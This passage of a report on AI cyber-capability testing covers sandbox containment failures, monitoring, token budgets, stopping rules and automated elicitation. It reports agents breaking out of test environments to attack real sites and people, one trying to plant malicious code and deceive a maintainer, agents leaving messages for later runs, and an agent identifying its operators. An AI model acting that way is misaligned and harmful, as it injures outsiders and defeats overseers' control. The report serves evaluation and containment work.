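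OpenAI patched the software and tightened the network restrictions. In late September it disclosed another breach, in which an agent in a supposedly offline training environment had reached an outside chatbot, and it paused training of its most advanced models. It resumed training in October but will not allow internet access during training until it has adequate safeguards.

Anthropic reviewed records of more than 141,000 past cyber evaluation runs and found three cases in which models had reached real systems from test environments run by third parties. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed until Anthropic told them. That is about one case per 47,000 runs, so an evaluator that did 10,000 similar runs a month could expect one roughly every five months. Evaluators who test more often therefore need a lower rate of containment failures per run.

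Irregular, a company that runs such tests for AI developers, ran one for OpenAI in which the model was told that it had no internet access, but the environment was connected. The name of a fictional target matched a real web domain, and the model attacked the real site, treating it as part of the exercise. Irregular later traced all the incidents its customers had disclosed back to the same fault in one evaluation scenario. It fixed the fault and notified those affected. It has also described further work on documenting its setups, sharing forensic evidence and rechecking its environments. Trying to reach the internet from inside the sandbox before each batch would probably have revealed the fault.

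In AISI's own incident, the agents had internet access because AISI had deliberately provided it so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. The incident therefore required neither a break-out nor a mistaken connection. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full capabilities. The evaluation compared an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs.

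In ten of those runs, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and to deceive its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that several cases had come close to causing it.

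The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, so no alert came until the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and terminated all the runs within an hour of the alert. To find out what else had happened, staff scanned the transcripts automatically and experts analysed them by hand.

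A short trial might not have revealed the problem. If one run in 35 goes wrong, as with GPT-5.6 Sol, ten trial runs will all go well about 75% of the time. AISI's runs also weren't fully separate. One agent left public messages and other material online for agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Attempts that can share material are not independent, which undermines the statistics as well as the containment.

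A growing number of companies have disclosed undesired behaviour by their agents. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* names Meta, Google and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI among them.

### Why instructions are a weak form of containment

The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that AISI had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do on the internet. Adding a prohibition to the prompt takes almost no effort and is worth doing, but experiments after the incident suggest that evaluators shouldn't rely on it.

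AISI recreated the situation in simulation and repeatedly edited Mythos 5's summary of its work so far to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The attack rate did not fall, according to The Indian Express. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. It often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people were part of the simulation. These experiments show that a model can attack even when it has the information that the target is real, but they don't test a clear prohibition, since telling a model that a target is real isn't quite the same as forbidding an attack.

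Models also differ a great deal. Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays, and three other models did so in between 0% and 13%, as reported by Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. An environment that caused no trouble with last month's model may be unsafe for the next one. AISI admitted that it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

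In October, AISI (2026) concluded that evaluation environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. This seems right, especially for capability tests, in which evaluators remove safeguards and push the model to do its best at a dangerous task.

### What AISI changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident and made three changes before resuming them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists the changes as tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring, and a reassessment of how it designs evaluations and their environments. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre supported the work.

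Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) mentions that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. After the incident, AISI planned to require staff to justify access. It was already using fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations.

Real-time monitoring is meant to flag or block out-of-scope actions. Inspect already lets evaluators write policies for approving an agent's tool calls. A human could not approve every call in an unattended run, but a program could allow calls that stay inside the range and, when one doesn't, block it and alert someone.

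Blocking also affects scores. If a monitor wrongly blocks one call in a thousand, a run with 1,000 calls has a 63% chance of at least one mistaken block. If every block ended the run, many capable models would look weak. A better design would return an error for a doubtful call, log the block and let the agent continue. It would end the run at once for anything that looks like a real attack on an outsider.

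Searching the infrastructure for mistakes is useful but wouldn't have been enough on its own. On 7 July, three weeks before the incident came to light, the AI Security Institute published an account of using frontier models to search its research platform for misconfigurations. Open internet access was a deliberate setting, so a search like this would probably not have flagged it. Someone also has to review the intended settings, preferably for each new model.

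US agencies have since published similar advice. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* summarises ten voluntary practices from 16 October for organisations that train and test highly capable agents. Operators should limit network access to a strict list of approved destinations and route traffic through a monitored gateway. They can place "canaries" in the environment, markers that reveal when an agent has got somewhere it shouldn't be. Before restarting agents after an incident, they should confirm that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms all work. This is in effect a known-answer check for containment, which an automated pipeline could run before every batch.

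Another recommended practice is to start or resume evaluations only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. This is harder to combine with frequent testing, because a separate meeting for every checkpoint would make unattended testing impossible. Leaders could instead approve a fixed configuration for a defined range of models, and the pipeline could be programmed not to start if anything had changed.

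### Realistic internet access or isolation

AISI had a sensible reason for allowing internet access. Human attackers look things up and download software. An isolated agent can do neither, so it may score lower than it would if an attacker were using it, which would widen the elicitation gap.

Containment can also make a test too easy. In its Zero Energy range, AISI turned off a set of Windows security features because they worked badly on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. The range took five months to design, build and secure for testing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. Evaluators therefore can't expect to produce a safe and realistic environment quickly for each new model.

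Evaluators can choose options between an open internet connection and none. They can put copies of common tools and documentation inside the sandbox, which gives an agent much of what it would look up without letting it send anything out. A gateway that allows only approved addresses is more flexible but riskier, because an approved website may accept uploads or have vulnerabilities. OpenAI's experience with its logging and authentication services shows that even a short list of approved addresses needs careful testing.

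Evaluators can also estimate how much isolation lowers the score by running a set of harmless tasks with and without internet access. They could then allow for that difference when they interpret isolated results on dangerous tasks. The difference may not be exactly the same there, so the allowance should be generous. Isolation is the better default when a model's safeguards are off, because evaluators can correct for an understated score with a wider safety margin but can't undo an attack on someone outside the test.

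An agent can learn a good deal about the people running its sandbox, even when the sandbox is closed. In April 2026, AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* reported on an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox on the institute's research platform. Although AISI had taken some precautions, the agent identified the organisation running it and one of the human operators, and worked out when AISI had done some of its research.

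Such information could help an agent deceive or target staff, and could contribute to evaluation awareness. Evaluators can remove obvious clues such as machine names, user accounts and file dates. The single-use infrastructure that the US agencies recommend should also help, because a freshly built machine contains fewer traces of earlier work. However, an agent could also learn from the versions and settings that evaluators need in the log, so the pipeline should store these details outside the sandbox.

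### What a containment failure does to the testing schedule

AISI's highest-risk cyber evaluations stopped for about two months, from late July until the last days of September, when AISI resumed most, but not all, of its evaluation activity. A stop that long matters a lot to a team that automated its tests to run them often. For the monthly tests with a one-week turnaround in the earlier table, it raises the worst-case growth before the next result from 1.24 times to about 1.76 times. That is most of the way to the 2.0 times faced by a team that tests every three months and takes a month to report.

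A fault in a shared environment can affect several developers at once, as Irregular's did. If those developers all use the same outside evaluator for their most demanding cyber tests, they may lose those tests at the same time.

Some tests can continue during a pause, such as multiple-choice quizzes, which give the model no tools and so leave little to contain. Long agentic tests are the most likely to stop, and they provide the best evidence about real attacks. Evaluators could prepare by keeping one fully offline range ready, with scores from earlier models for comparison. This range would probably understate what a new model can do, but evaluators could still see a large jump in the score while the more realistic ranges were out of use.

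## Choosing how much compute each test gets

Someone has to set the token budget for each run, even when the pipeline works. A small budget can make a model look weaker than it is, while a large one makes every test slower and more expensive.

Extra tokens let an agent take more steps, plan, check its work and recover from mistakes. Extra tokens used to make little difference, because older agents lost track of what they had done and their scores levelled off early. That changed for cyber tasks with the frontier models released around November 2025, according to *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI published with Irregular in March 2026.

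AISI and Irregular each ran part of their private cyber suites on models released before and during that month. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. To fit long runs into the models' context windows, AISI used compaction, which replaces the older parts of a run with a summary. The recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than is typical in the field. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so each further gain of that size takes twice as much extra compute as the last. AISI cautioned that its samples were too small to give precise success rates.

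AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the estimated 80% time horizon of frontier models on narrow cyber tasks rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is less certain because large budgets bring success rates closer to the suite's ceiling. A METR note on measures of agent capability quotes AISI as finding that, without the 2.5-million-token cap, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon.

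The budget also affects how fast models seem to improve. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. Horizons doubled every 40 to 50 days instead of every 67 to 91, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. With a doubling time of 45 days, an evaluator who tests monthly and reports within a week could be behind by a factor of about 1.8 before the next result, compared with the 1.24 calculated earlier for a four-month doubling time.

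Larger budgets raise scores much more on some benchmarks than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, by McFadyen and four colleagues, tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks outside cyber, using the same simple scaffold. Raising the budget well above the usual published level added about 12 percentage points on both FrontierMath, which contains hard mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, which contains expert-level questions. The gain was only 0.3 points on HealthBench, which tests medical advice, and 0.3 to 1.3 points on two software engineering benchmarks. The usual budgets for the software benchmarks can already reach 7 million to 16 million tokens, so there was less left to gain.

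McFadyen and colleagues added results from 71 of AISI's capture-the-flag tasks. All ten models tested on them were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even the larger budget gives only a lower bound on the models' ability at these tasks.

Newer models did better mostly by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. They didn't consistently use fewer tokens. A small fixed budget is therefore likely to hide more of a new model's ability than of an old one's, which makes it a poor choice for a safety test.

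### One long attempt or several short ones

An evaluator can use 50 million tokens on a task as one long run or as ten runs of 5 million. During a long run, an agent builds up knowledge of its target, such as a map of the network and stolen passwords. A fresh run has to find all this again, but it may avoid a mistake that the long run never recovered from. If each short run has an independent 20% chance of success, at least one of ten will succeed 89% of the time. But if the attack needs 30 million tokens in a single run, all ten will fail.

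McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with several short ones at the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any run solved it. Splitting the budget across ten runs raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath only from 62.5% to 65.3%. On tasks where the agent works in a persistent environment, short runs matched a single long one only when the total budget reached several million tokens or more. The newest models gained least from splitting, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath.

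A very long run may be less effective than a few shorter ones with the same total compute. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that after the first few compactions, agents improved no faster than they would have by starting again independently and keeping the best attempt. On a shape-packing puzzle with 100 million tokens in total, three sessions beat both one long session and ten short ones. The three sessions rated 264 Elo points above the single session, which on the usual Elo formula means winning about 82% of head-to-head comparisons.

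A few long runs therefore seem a sensible default for cyber ranges, although the puzzle is very different from a network attack. Scoring a model by its best run is fair only if an attacker could tell which run had worked. An attacker could easily check a captured flag, but would find it much harder to tell whether a plausible-looking laboratory protocol works.

A single long run also shows what the agent had achieved at every smaller budget, so evaluators can draw a capability curve without separate, shorter runs. But METR points out that an agent may work differently if it knows when it will be stopped. Its score after 2.5 million tokens of a 50-million-token run may be lower than if it had planned for 2.5 million. Ideally, evaluators would tell each agent its budget and check a few points on the curve with separate runs.

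### How many tokens a long task needs

A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI compared the human time for a task with the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve it, across 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. The relationship was a power law,

tokens = c × (human time)^b,

where c is a constant and the exponent b is roughly 0.7 to 1.0. With b at 1.0, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice the tokens. With b at 0.7, it needs about 1.6 times as many.

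The rough token figures that AISI gives alongside the exponent do not fit it well. AISI gives thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. A 40-hour working week is 2,400 minutes, so going from a minute to a week would multiply the tokens by 2,400 with an exponent of 1.0 and by only about 230 with an exponent of 0.7. AISI's figures rise about a millionfold, which would require an exponent of about 1.8.

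AISI marked this analysis as forthcoming, so it isn't yet clear from the published account which figures are better. The fit used the successful run with the fewest tokens for each task, whereas the rough figures may describe more typical token use. The exponent may also be too low, because tasks that need more tokens than the cap never appear among the successes, which flattens the top of the fitted line. *Think Fast* (2026), which studies what models can do without writing out their reasoning, found in a separate comparison that tasks taking humans ten times as long used about 15 times as many reasoning tokens. That gives an exponent of about 1.2, though for a different kind of task.

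The uncertainty in the exponent matters most for very long tasks. No model that the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested could complete The Last Ones, its 20-hour range, with a budget below 30 million tokens. From there, a task eight times as long would need about 130 million tokens with an exponent of 0.7, 240 million with 1.0 and 1.3 billion with 1.8. The human times are rough too, since an earlier AISI study put its corporate network range at 14 hours. The power law can suggest a starting budget, but evaluators still have to check whether performance has levelled off at that budget.

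A large compute budget can still be reasonable. The forum post *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use* separates two reasons why running models now costs more: the tasks are larger, or the model costs more relative to a human doing the same task. If cost grows in proportion to task length (an exponent of 1.0), longer tasks raise the bill without making the model more expensive relative to a person. In AISI's study with Irregular, a run with a 50-million-token cap cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Most attackers could afford that, so a test capped at 2.5 million tokens can understate what even a poorly funded attacker could do.

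### What depth costs when tests are frequent

A suite about the size of AISI's, with 80 tasks and five runs of each, has 400 runs. Together they use at most 1 billion tokens if each run is capped at 2.5 million, and at most 20 billion if the cap is 50 million.

AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost at most $60 each, or $1.20 per million tokens if the $60 run used its whole token budget. The table applies this rate to both suites. The rate dates from March 2026 and covers input and output tokens together. A newer model could cost considerably more or less.

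| Cap per run | Tokens per round, at most | One round | Monthly for a year | Weekly for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 1 billion | $1,200 | $14,400 | $62,400 |
| 50 million | 20 billion | $24,000 | $288,000 | $1.25 million |

Actual spending should be lower, because many runs finish before the cap. At AISI's average of $10 per run, a round with the larger cap would cost $4,000, or $48,000 a year if repeated monthly. A developer that spends heavily on training could easily afford this for one suite, even on many checkpoints. An institute that tests ten models a month in three areas of risk would find it harder to afford. At the rate in the table, it would pay about $430,000 a year with the smaller cap and $8.6 million with the larger one, even if evaluations don't become more expensive.

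Time can limit testing more than money does. If a provider accepted 10 million tokens a minute, the small round would need at least 100 minutes and the large one more than 33 hours. So evaluators have good reason to look for runs they can skip.

### Stopping once the answer is clear

Most evaluations repeat every task the same number of times, even if the first few attempts have already given a clear answer. Inspect lets evaluators use a stopping rule instead. According to AISI's *Early Stopping*, the rule receives each score as a run finishes, and Inspect applies it before starting the next one. If the rule's condition for stopping is met, Inspect skips that run and logs the skip so that others can check the decision later.

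AISI's free optstop package supplies such a rule. It uses credible intervals, ranges that contain the true value with a stated probability (97% by default), given the data and some starting assumptions. Evaluators first put the tasks in random order, so that the early results don't all come from the easiest ones. They also choose how narrow the intervals must be.

The package then tracks uncertainty at two levels. For each task, it estimates the model's success rate from the attempts so far, and skips the remaining attempts once the interval around that estimate is narrow enough. For a group of tasks, it fits a hierarchical model, which treats the tasks as different but related. The estimate for a task with only two attempts therefore draws partly on the other tasks' results, while the estimate for a task with many attempts depends mostly on its own. When the interval around the group's average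 is narrow enough, optstop stops testing the group. The target is typically an interval five percentage points wide, or about 2.5 points either side of the estimated average.

Some intervals narrow so slowly that they would never reach the target in practice, so optstop also has a stabilisation rule. It fits a straight line to the most recent interval widths and stops the runs if the line is nearly flat and there is no sign that the narrowing is about to speed up. If neither rule applies, all the planned runs go ahead.

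Stopping early is riskiest when a model almost always fails, because a rare success may be what the evaluators are looking for. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so a target of five points effectively becomes one point. It also makes the stabilisation rule five times stricter.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) tested optstop in nine settings, covering three kinds of scoring at three levels of performance. The tests used public benchmarks, including the science questions of GPQA Diamond and the writing tasks of WritingBench. Each setting had about 200 items, with ten attempts at each. Every planned run was completed while optstop recorded where it would have stopped, so the full and shortened scores could be compared. Optstop would have saved between 57% and 97% of the runs. For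 pass-or-fail scoring, the kind used in capture-the-flag challenges, the savings were 59% to 84%. The shortened scores differed from the full ones by 0.6 percentage points on average and 2.2 at most.

None of the nine settings involved long agent tasks, where the savings could be much smaller. If a model had a 50% chance of solving each task in the 80-task suite, a 97% interval for its average would still be about 11 points wide after all 400 runs. Narrowing it to five points would take nearly 1,900 runs, so the precision rule would save nothing. The rule would do better if the model nearly always solved some tasks and nearly always failed others. But with only five attempts at each task, the interval for a single task would be far too wide to justify stopping.

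A stopping rule also can't skip any attempts until earlier ones finish, so using one gives up some of the time that parallel runs save. Evaluators can compromise by launching two or three attempts together and then deciding whether to launch more.

The safeguard for rare successes never activated in the nine settings, because even the weakest model scored about 5%. Pilditch tested it separately on made-up data with a true success rate of about 0.65%. The software stopped after 120 runs and estimated 2.7% without the safeguard, but continued to 910 runs and estimated 0.8% with it. In that experiment, the safeguard activated when the estimated success rate was below 10%, whereas the present default threshold is 1%. With the default, an early estimate of 2.7% might therefore keep the safeguard from activating when it is needed. Evaluators looking for rare successes should probably raise the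 threshold.

AISI's *Optimal stopping* recommends adopting the package gradually. An evaluator can first apply it to finished evaluations, then run it alongside live ones without letting it stop them, and let it stop runs only once its estimates have matched the full results. A team that tests agents should do this on its own agent tasks, since the published savings come from short question-and-answer tasks.

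### When a model never succeeds

If a model fails every attempt, its success rate may still be well above zero. Suppose its true rate is p and the attempts are independent. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that would still produce this result 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

If a model fails a task in all n attempts, the rule of three puts the upper bound on its success rate at about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The bound is about 10% after 30 failures and 1% after 300. The rule is accurate for large n but gives somewhat too high a bound for small n. After five failures it gives 60%, while the exact bound is 45%, so a model that fails five times out of five could still have nearly an even chance of solving the task on each attempt.

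Pooling runs across tasks gives a tighter bound on the average success rate, but not on the rate for any single task. If a model fails all 400 runs of an 80-task suite, five per task, its average success rate is probably below 0.75%. It could still have a 45% chance of success on one of the tasks, and that task may be the most dangerous. Lowering the bound on a single task to 1% would take 300 runs, or up to 15 billion tokens at 50 million per run, which would cost $18,000 at $1.20 per million tokens.

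How low the bound needs to be depends on what happens to an attacker who fails. Irregular has proposed a useful measure, the cost per success, which divides the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. If an attempt costs $10 and works 5% of the time, a success costs $200 on average. That is very cheap for an attacker who can retry unnoticed, but an attacker whose failures set off an alarm will probably not get the 20 tries that a success takes on average.

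The cost per success usually falls as the token budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that would fail anyway. AISI suggests looking for the budget where this cost is lowest. That budget is a good estimate of what an economical attacker would choose, but it is too low for finding out what a determined state could do, because the model may solve the hardest tasks only with a much larger budget.

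The bound also applies only to the budget and scaffold used in the test. If a task needs 30 million tokens, 300 failures at 2.5 million tokens are little evidence of whether the model could do it with enough tokens.

### Setting budgets for routine and deep tests

A routine test should use the same token cap for every model, so that a change in the score reflects a change in the model. The AI Security Institute keeps a cap of 2.5 million tokens when tracking the trend in cyber time horizons, though it acknowledges that this understates what frontier models can do. A low cap also delays saturation, but evaluators must then correct for the capability it leaves unmeasured.

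They can do this with the alarm formula from the section on scheduling, in which g is the factor by which a low-compute test understates a model. AISI's frontier estimates of 2 and 14 hours put g at about 7 from the difference in budget alone, without allowing for better scaffolds. In the earlier example, the threshold is 40 hours and two months pass between a crossing and the end of a deep evaluation. With a doubling time of four months, a g of 7 lowers the alarm level from 19 hours to about 4. With a doubling time of 45 days, the alarm level is 2.3 hours, barely above AISI's 2-hour frontier estimate. The factor of 7 comes from narrow cyber tasks and would be far too high for a test like HealthBench, where more compute hardly helps.

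A few long runs in each routine round can show whether g is changing. Two attempts at each of the ten hardest tasks, capped at 50 million tokens per attempt, add at most a billion tokens. This doubles the maximum token use of a small round, but the total is still a tenth of what a deep round uses.

For a deep test, the threat model and the longest task should determine the starting budget. An evaluator concerned about 20-hour attacks should allow well over 30 million tokens, because even the most efficient model needed 30 million for The Last Ones. Evaluators can then check how much the score rose over the last doubling of the budget. McFadyen and colleagues consider a curve level if, over that doubling, it rose at a rate of less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens.

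This criterion is very sensitive to chance. A doubling of compute is about 0.3 of a tenfold increase on the logarithmic scale, so the curve counts as flat only if the score rises by less than 0.3 points. In a suite of 400 runs, one late success adds 0.25 points and two add 0.5, so a single extra success can decide the result. Evaluators should therefore also look at which tasks the model solved late. One late success on the hardest task in the suite is a good reason to continue.

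If the curve is still rising, the evaluator can double the cap and resume only the unsuccessful runs from their saved state. If 240 of the 400 runs have succeeded, raising the cap from 50 million to 100 million tokens for the other 160 adds at most 8 billion tokens, or $9,600 at the same rate. A resumed run can differ from one that had the larger budget from the start, because the agent may have planned for a smaller one. If the money runs out before the curve levels off, the report should give the score as a lower bound and show the whole curve.

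Reliably forecasting scores from runs with small token budgets would avoid much of this expense, and AISI is developing methods to do so. The simplest approach is to assume that each doubling of the budget will keep adding the same number of points. Suppose a model scores 20% at 625,000 tokens, 24% at 1.25 million and 28% at 2.5 million. There are about 4.3 further doublings up to 50 million, so the forecast is about 45%. If the true gain per doubling is between 2.5 and 5.5 points, the score at 50 million could be anywhere from 39% to 52%, and the gain may also change as the budget grows.

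This approach fails on a task that models solve only at large budgets. If a test records only whether the model completed The Last Ones, the score is zero at every budget below 30 million tokens, and so is any forecast based on those scores. Counting completed steps instead provides data to forecast from. AISI found in earlier work that the number of steps completed on its ranges rose steadily with the logarithm of the budget and had not levelled off by 100 million tokens.

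Evaluators can test their forecasts by writing one down before each deep test and comparing it with the result. They could then use the errors from past models to set a margin for the next model's forecast. The margin should be generous, because newer models have tended to gain more from large compute budgets than older ones, so a forecast based on older models will probably be too low.

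## Automating capability elicitation

Extra tokens raise a score only if the prompt, tools and scaffold let the model use them well. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) let an agent take more and more steps on hacking challenges. Its score stopped improving at 40 rounds of interaction, and it often got stuck repeating the same command. A researcher who read the transcripts would notice the loop and change the scaffold. AISI cites research suggesting that elicitation, which includes changes like this, can improve a model as much as five to twenty times more training compute would.

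### How people elicit

AISI has turned its own practice into a checklist. Before changing anything, researchers establish a baseline, decide which comparison they will analyse and run a small pilot. They also check that no answers have leaked from the final tasks into the ones they tune on. Then they find and fix gross failures, make sure the model uses its tools properly, and try prompting techniques that might help, such as asking it to reason step by step. They report what failed as well as what worked, so that colleagues don't repeat failed approaches. AISI treats the more creative parts of the work as evolving norms, and researchers who follow the checklist still have to come up with the ideas themselves.

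In 2024 METR published guidelines that are closer to a procedure a machine could follow. Evaluators work on a development suite and sort the failures by how easily more effort would fix them. "Spurious" failures have nothing to do with ability, such as when a bug cuts off the task instructions or the model submits an unchecked answer with most of its budget left. Evaluators should remove all of these, even ones that first appear in the final test, by rerunning the task or counting the run as a success. "Real" failures have no obvious fix, such as when a model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. Evaluators try to fix these on the development suite but must not correct any that remain in the final test. METR calls fixes that help on some tasks and hurt on others "tradeoffs". For example, checking every step reduces an agent's mistakes but may use up its tokens.

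Under METR's guidelines, elicitation can end once no spurious failures remain and evaluators have dealt with every major cause of failure. If new kinds of failure keep appearing, dealing with the five biggest is enough. The evaluators then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and ideally another team later tries to prove them wrong. METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way and described its advice as informed guesses.

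METR's later work on time horizons shows how much labour elicitation can take. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models it tested, did less tuning for the rest, and treats the published horizons as lower bounds.

### The elicitation loop

An eliciting agent can take over most of this cycle:

1. A program runs the target model on the development tasks with a starting set-up, and stores the scores and transcripts.
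2. The eliciting agent reads failed transcripts and works out a likely cause.
3. It changes the prompt, the scaffold, the way of choosing among attempts or the model's training.
4. The program checks that the new version works at all, then runs it on the development tasks.
5. The program keeps the new version if it beats the best one so far by a set margin, and otherwise drops it.
6. The loop returns to step 2 until several rounds in a row bring no gain or the budget is spent.
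7. Evaluators run the best version once on held-out tasks and report that score.

In symbols, let D(S) be the target model's average score on the development tasks with set-up S. The program keeps a new set-up S′ if

D(S′) > D(S_best) + m,

where m is a margin that the evaluators choose in advance.

In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) built a loop of this kind to improve scaffolds. Their eliciting agent was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6. It typically tried about 60 scaffolds over 20 rounds and never saw results from the held-out tasks. The loop saved every earlier scaffold with its scores and transcripts, and the agent chose which files to read. In the most demanding setting, it opened a median of 82 files per round.

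On a text classification problem, the median scaffold reached 50.0% accuracy when the agent could read raw transcripts, but only 34.6% when it saw just the code and scores of earlier attempts. Adding summaries written by a language model raised the median only to 34.9%, perhaps because a summary can easily leave out the detail that explains a failure.

The stopping rule can be simple. *HERO* (2026) reran this method on four programming benchmarks and stopped the search after a set number of runs, which took 4 to 11 rounds. It kept the original scaffold if no candidate had beaten it.

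Deciding which changes to keep is harder, because scores are noisy. Suppose there are 54 development tasks, and a change raises the true success rate on each from 50% to 55%. With one run per task, even a program that accepts any increase in score, however small, would discard this improvement about a third of the time. With five runs per task, it would do so about 13% of the time.

Most of the cost comes from running the target model. Testing 60 versions once on each of 54 tasks takes 3,240 runs. At $10 per run, the average given earlier for cyber tasks with a 50-million-token cap, the search would cost $32,400, about eight times the cost of the $4,000 round of testing it prepares for. A cap of 2.5 million tokens would reduce the cost to at most $9,720, but a scaffold that works well in short runs may not work well in long ones.

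The rounds also have to run one after another. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy range took 15.4 hours. At that length, 20 rounds would take almost 13 days, however many machines run in parallel. Automation saves researchers' time, but a full search on long tasks is still too slow to repeat for every checkpoint.

### Searching over prompts

The easiest thing to change is the text that the target model reads. Wei and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model, using 36 challenges from a hacking competition for high school students. The target model also served as the eliciting agent. After each failed attempt, it read its transcript and wrote revised advice to itself, which the program added to the task description for the next attempt.

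The model's success rate on a single attempt was 58%. Eight hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, cost less than $36 and raised that rate by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 81%. Revised advice worked better than plain retries, even though the same budget would have paid for 33 retries but only 15 rounds of revised advice.

Part of that rise comes from having more attempts, since the baseline counts one attempt and the final figure counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. The model also revised its advice using the same tasks that supplied the final score, and a program confirmed each correct flag. This is a reasonable imitation of an attacker who can try the same target repeatedly and see what works, but it is weak evidence that the advice would help on a new target, which held-out tasks would test.

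Other methods search for one prompt that works across a whole type of task. *GEPA* (2025) describes an optimiser that tries a prompt, writes down what went wrong, and combines lessons from the best candidates. Across six tasks, it outperformed a standard reinforcement learning method by 6% on average, with up to 35 times fewer runs. It also beat the leading earlier prompt optimiser by more than 10%. Reinforcement learning uses only a score from each run, whereas a written reflection can identify the mistake, so a few runs can be enough. The tasks included competition mathematics, but none tested a dangerous capability.

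### Searching over scaffolds and tools

Changing the scaffold gives the eliciting agent more options. It can add a planning stage, change what the model remembers, or have the model check its work before submitting. Lee and colleagues tried 40 new scaffolds over 20 rounds of search on text classification, with the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B as the target. The scaffold selected by the search reached 48.6% accuracy on held-out questions, compared with 40.9% for the best hand-designed scaffold.

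Results varied widely around that average. Accuracy at predicting criminal charges from case descriptions rose from 29% to 45%, but accuracy on a chemistry dataset fell from 16% to 14%. In other experiments, a scaffold found by the search raised scores on olympiad-level mathematics by an average of 4.7 points across five models not used in the search. On TerminalBench-2, a test of coding agents, a scaffold from the search outperformed every other reported scaffold for Claude Haiku 4.5. These results all come from ordinary tasks rather than dangerous-capability evaluations.

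Wei and colleagues ran a scaffold search on hacking challenges, again with the target model as its own eliciting agent. The search found workflows that succeeded more often than the original, but progress was erratic because the agent received only scores on the development tasks. An agent that could also read transcripts would probably do better, given how much they helped in *Meta-Harness*. Each round used about two GPU-hours, so an eight-hour budget that includes the final test allows only three rounds.

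An automated search may mostly make a model more reliable at things it could already do. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Elicitation or Expansion?* by giving models up to 128 attempts at each task, with the original scaffold and with an optimised one. On the criminal charges dataset, the optimised scaffold raised GPT-OSS-20B's average success rate on a single attempt by 25 points. With 64 attempts, however, the model solved 53 of 100 tasks at least once using the original scaffold and 56 using the optimised one, gaining seven tasks and losing four.

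Losing tasks matters when the aim is to find out what a model could possibly do, so an evaluator should keep the original scaffold in the final measurement and count a task as within reach if the model solves it with at least one of the two scaffolds. Counted this way, the model solves 60 tasks on this dataset, as many as the six-times-larger GPT-OSS-120B solved with the basic scaffold, although using both scaffolds takes twice as many attempts.

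Scaffolds can improve a model's performance more when it has to gather information. One question was who produced the film *Blow Out*. The original scaffold repeated the question in its second search and never found the right page in 128 attempts. The optimised scaffold searched for the name it had just found, and the model answered correctly 122 times. Network attacks also depend on following up what each step reveals, so they may be more like this case than like classification.

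Optimising the scaffold still helped less on hard tasks. On the hard questions in the same dataset, Kim and colleagues found that the optimised scaffolds solved 71% to 73% within 128 attempts, compared with 71% for the original scaffold and 78% for a larger model. On hard tasks that simulate the use of everyday apps, the optimised scaffolds solved 89% to 92%, compared with 83% for the original, but they did no better than the original with more reasoning effort. None of these tasks was dangerous, but if results on dangerous tasks are similar, an evaluator should combine a scaffold search with more reasoning and a larger token budget, especially on the tasks closest to a capability threshold.

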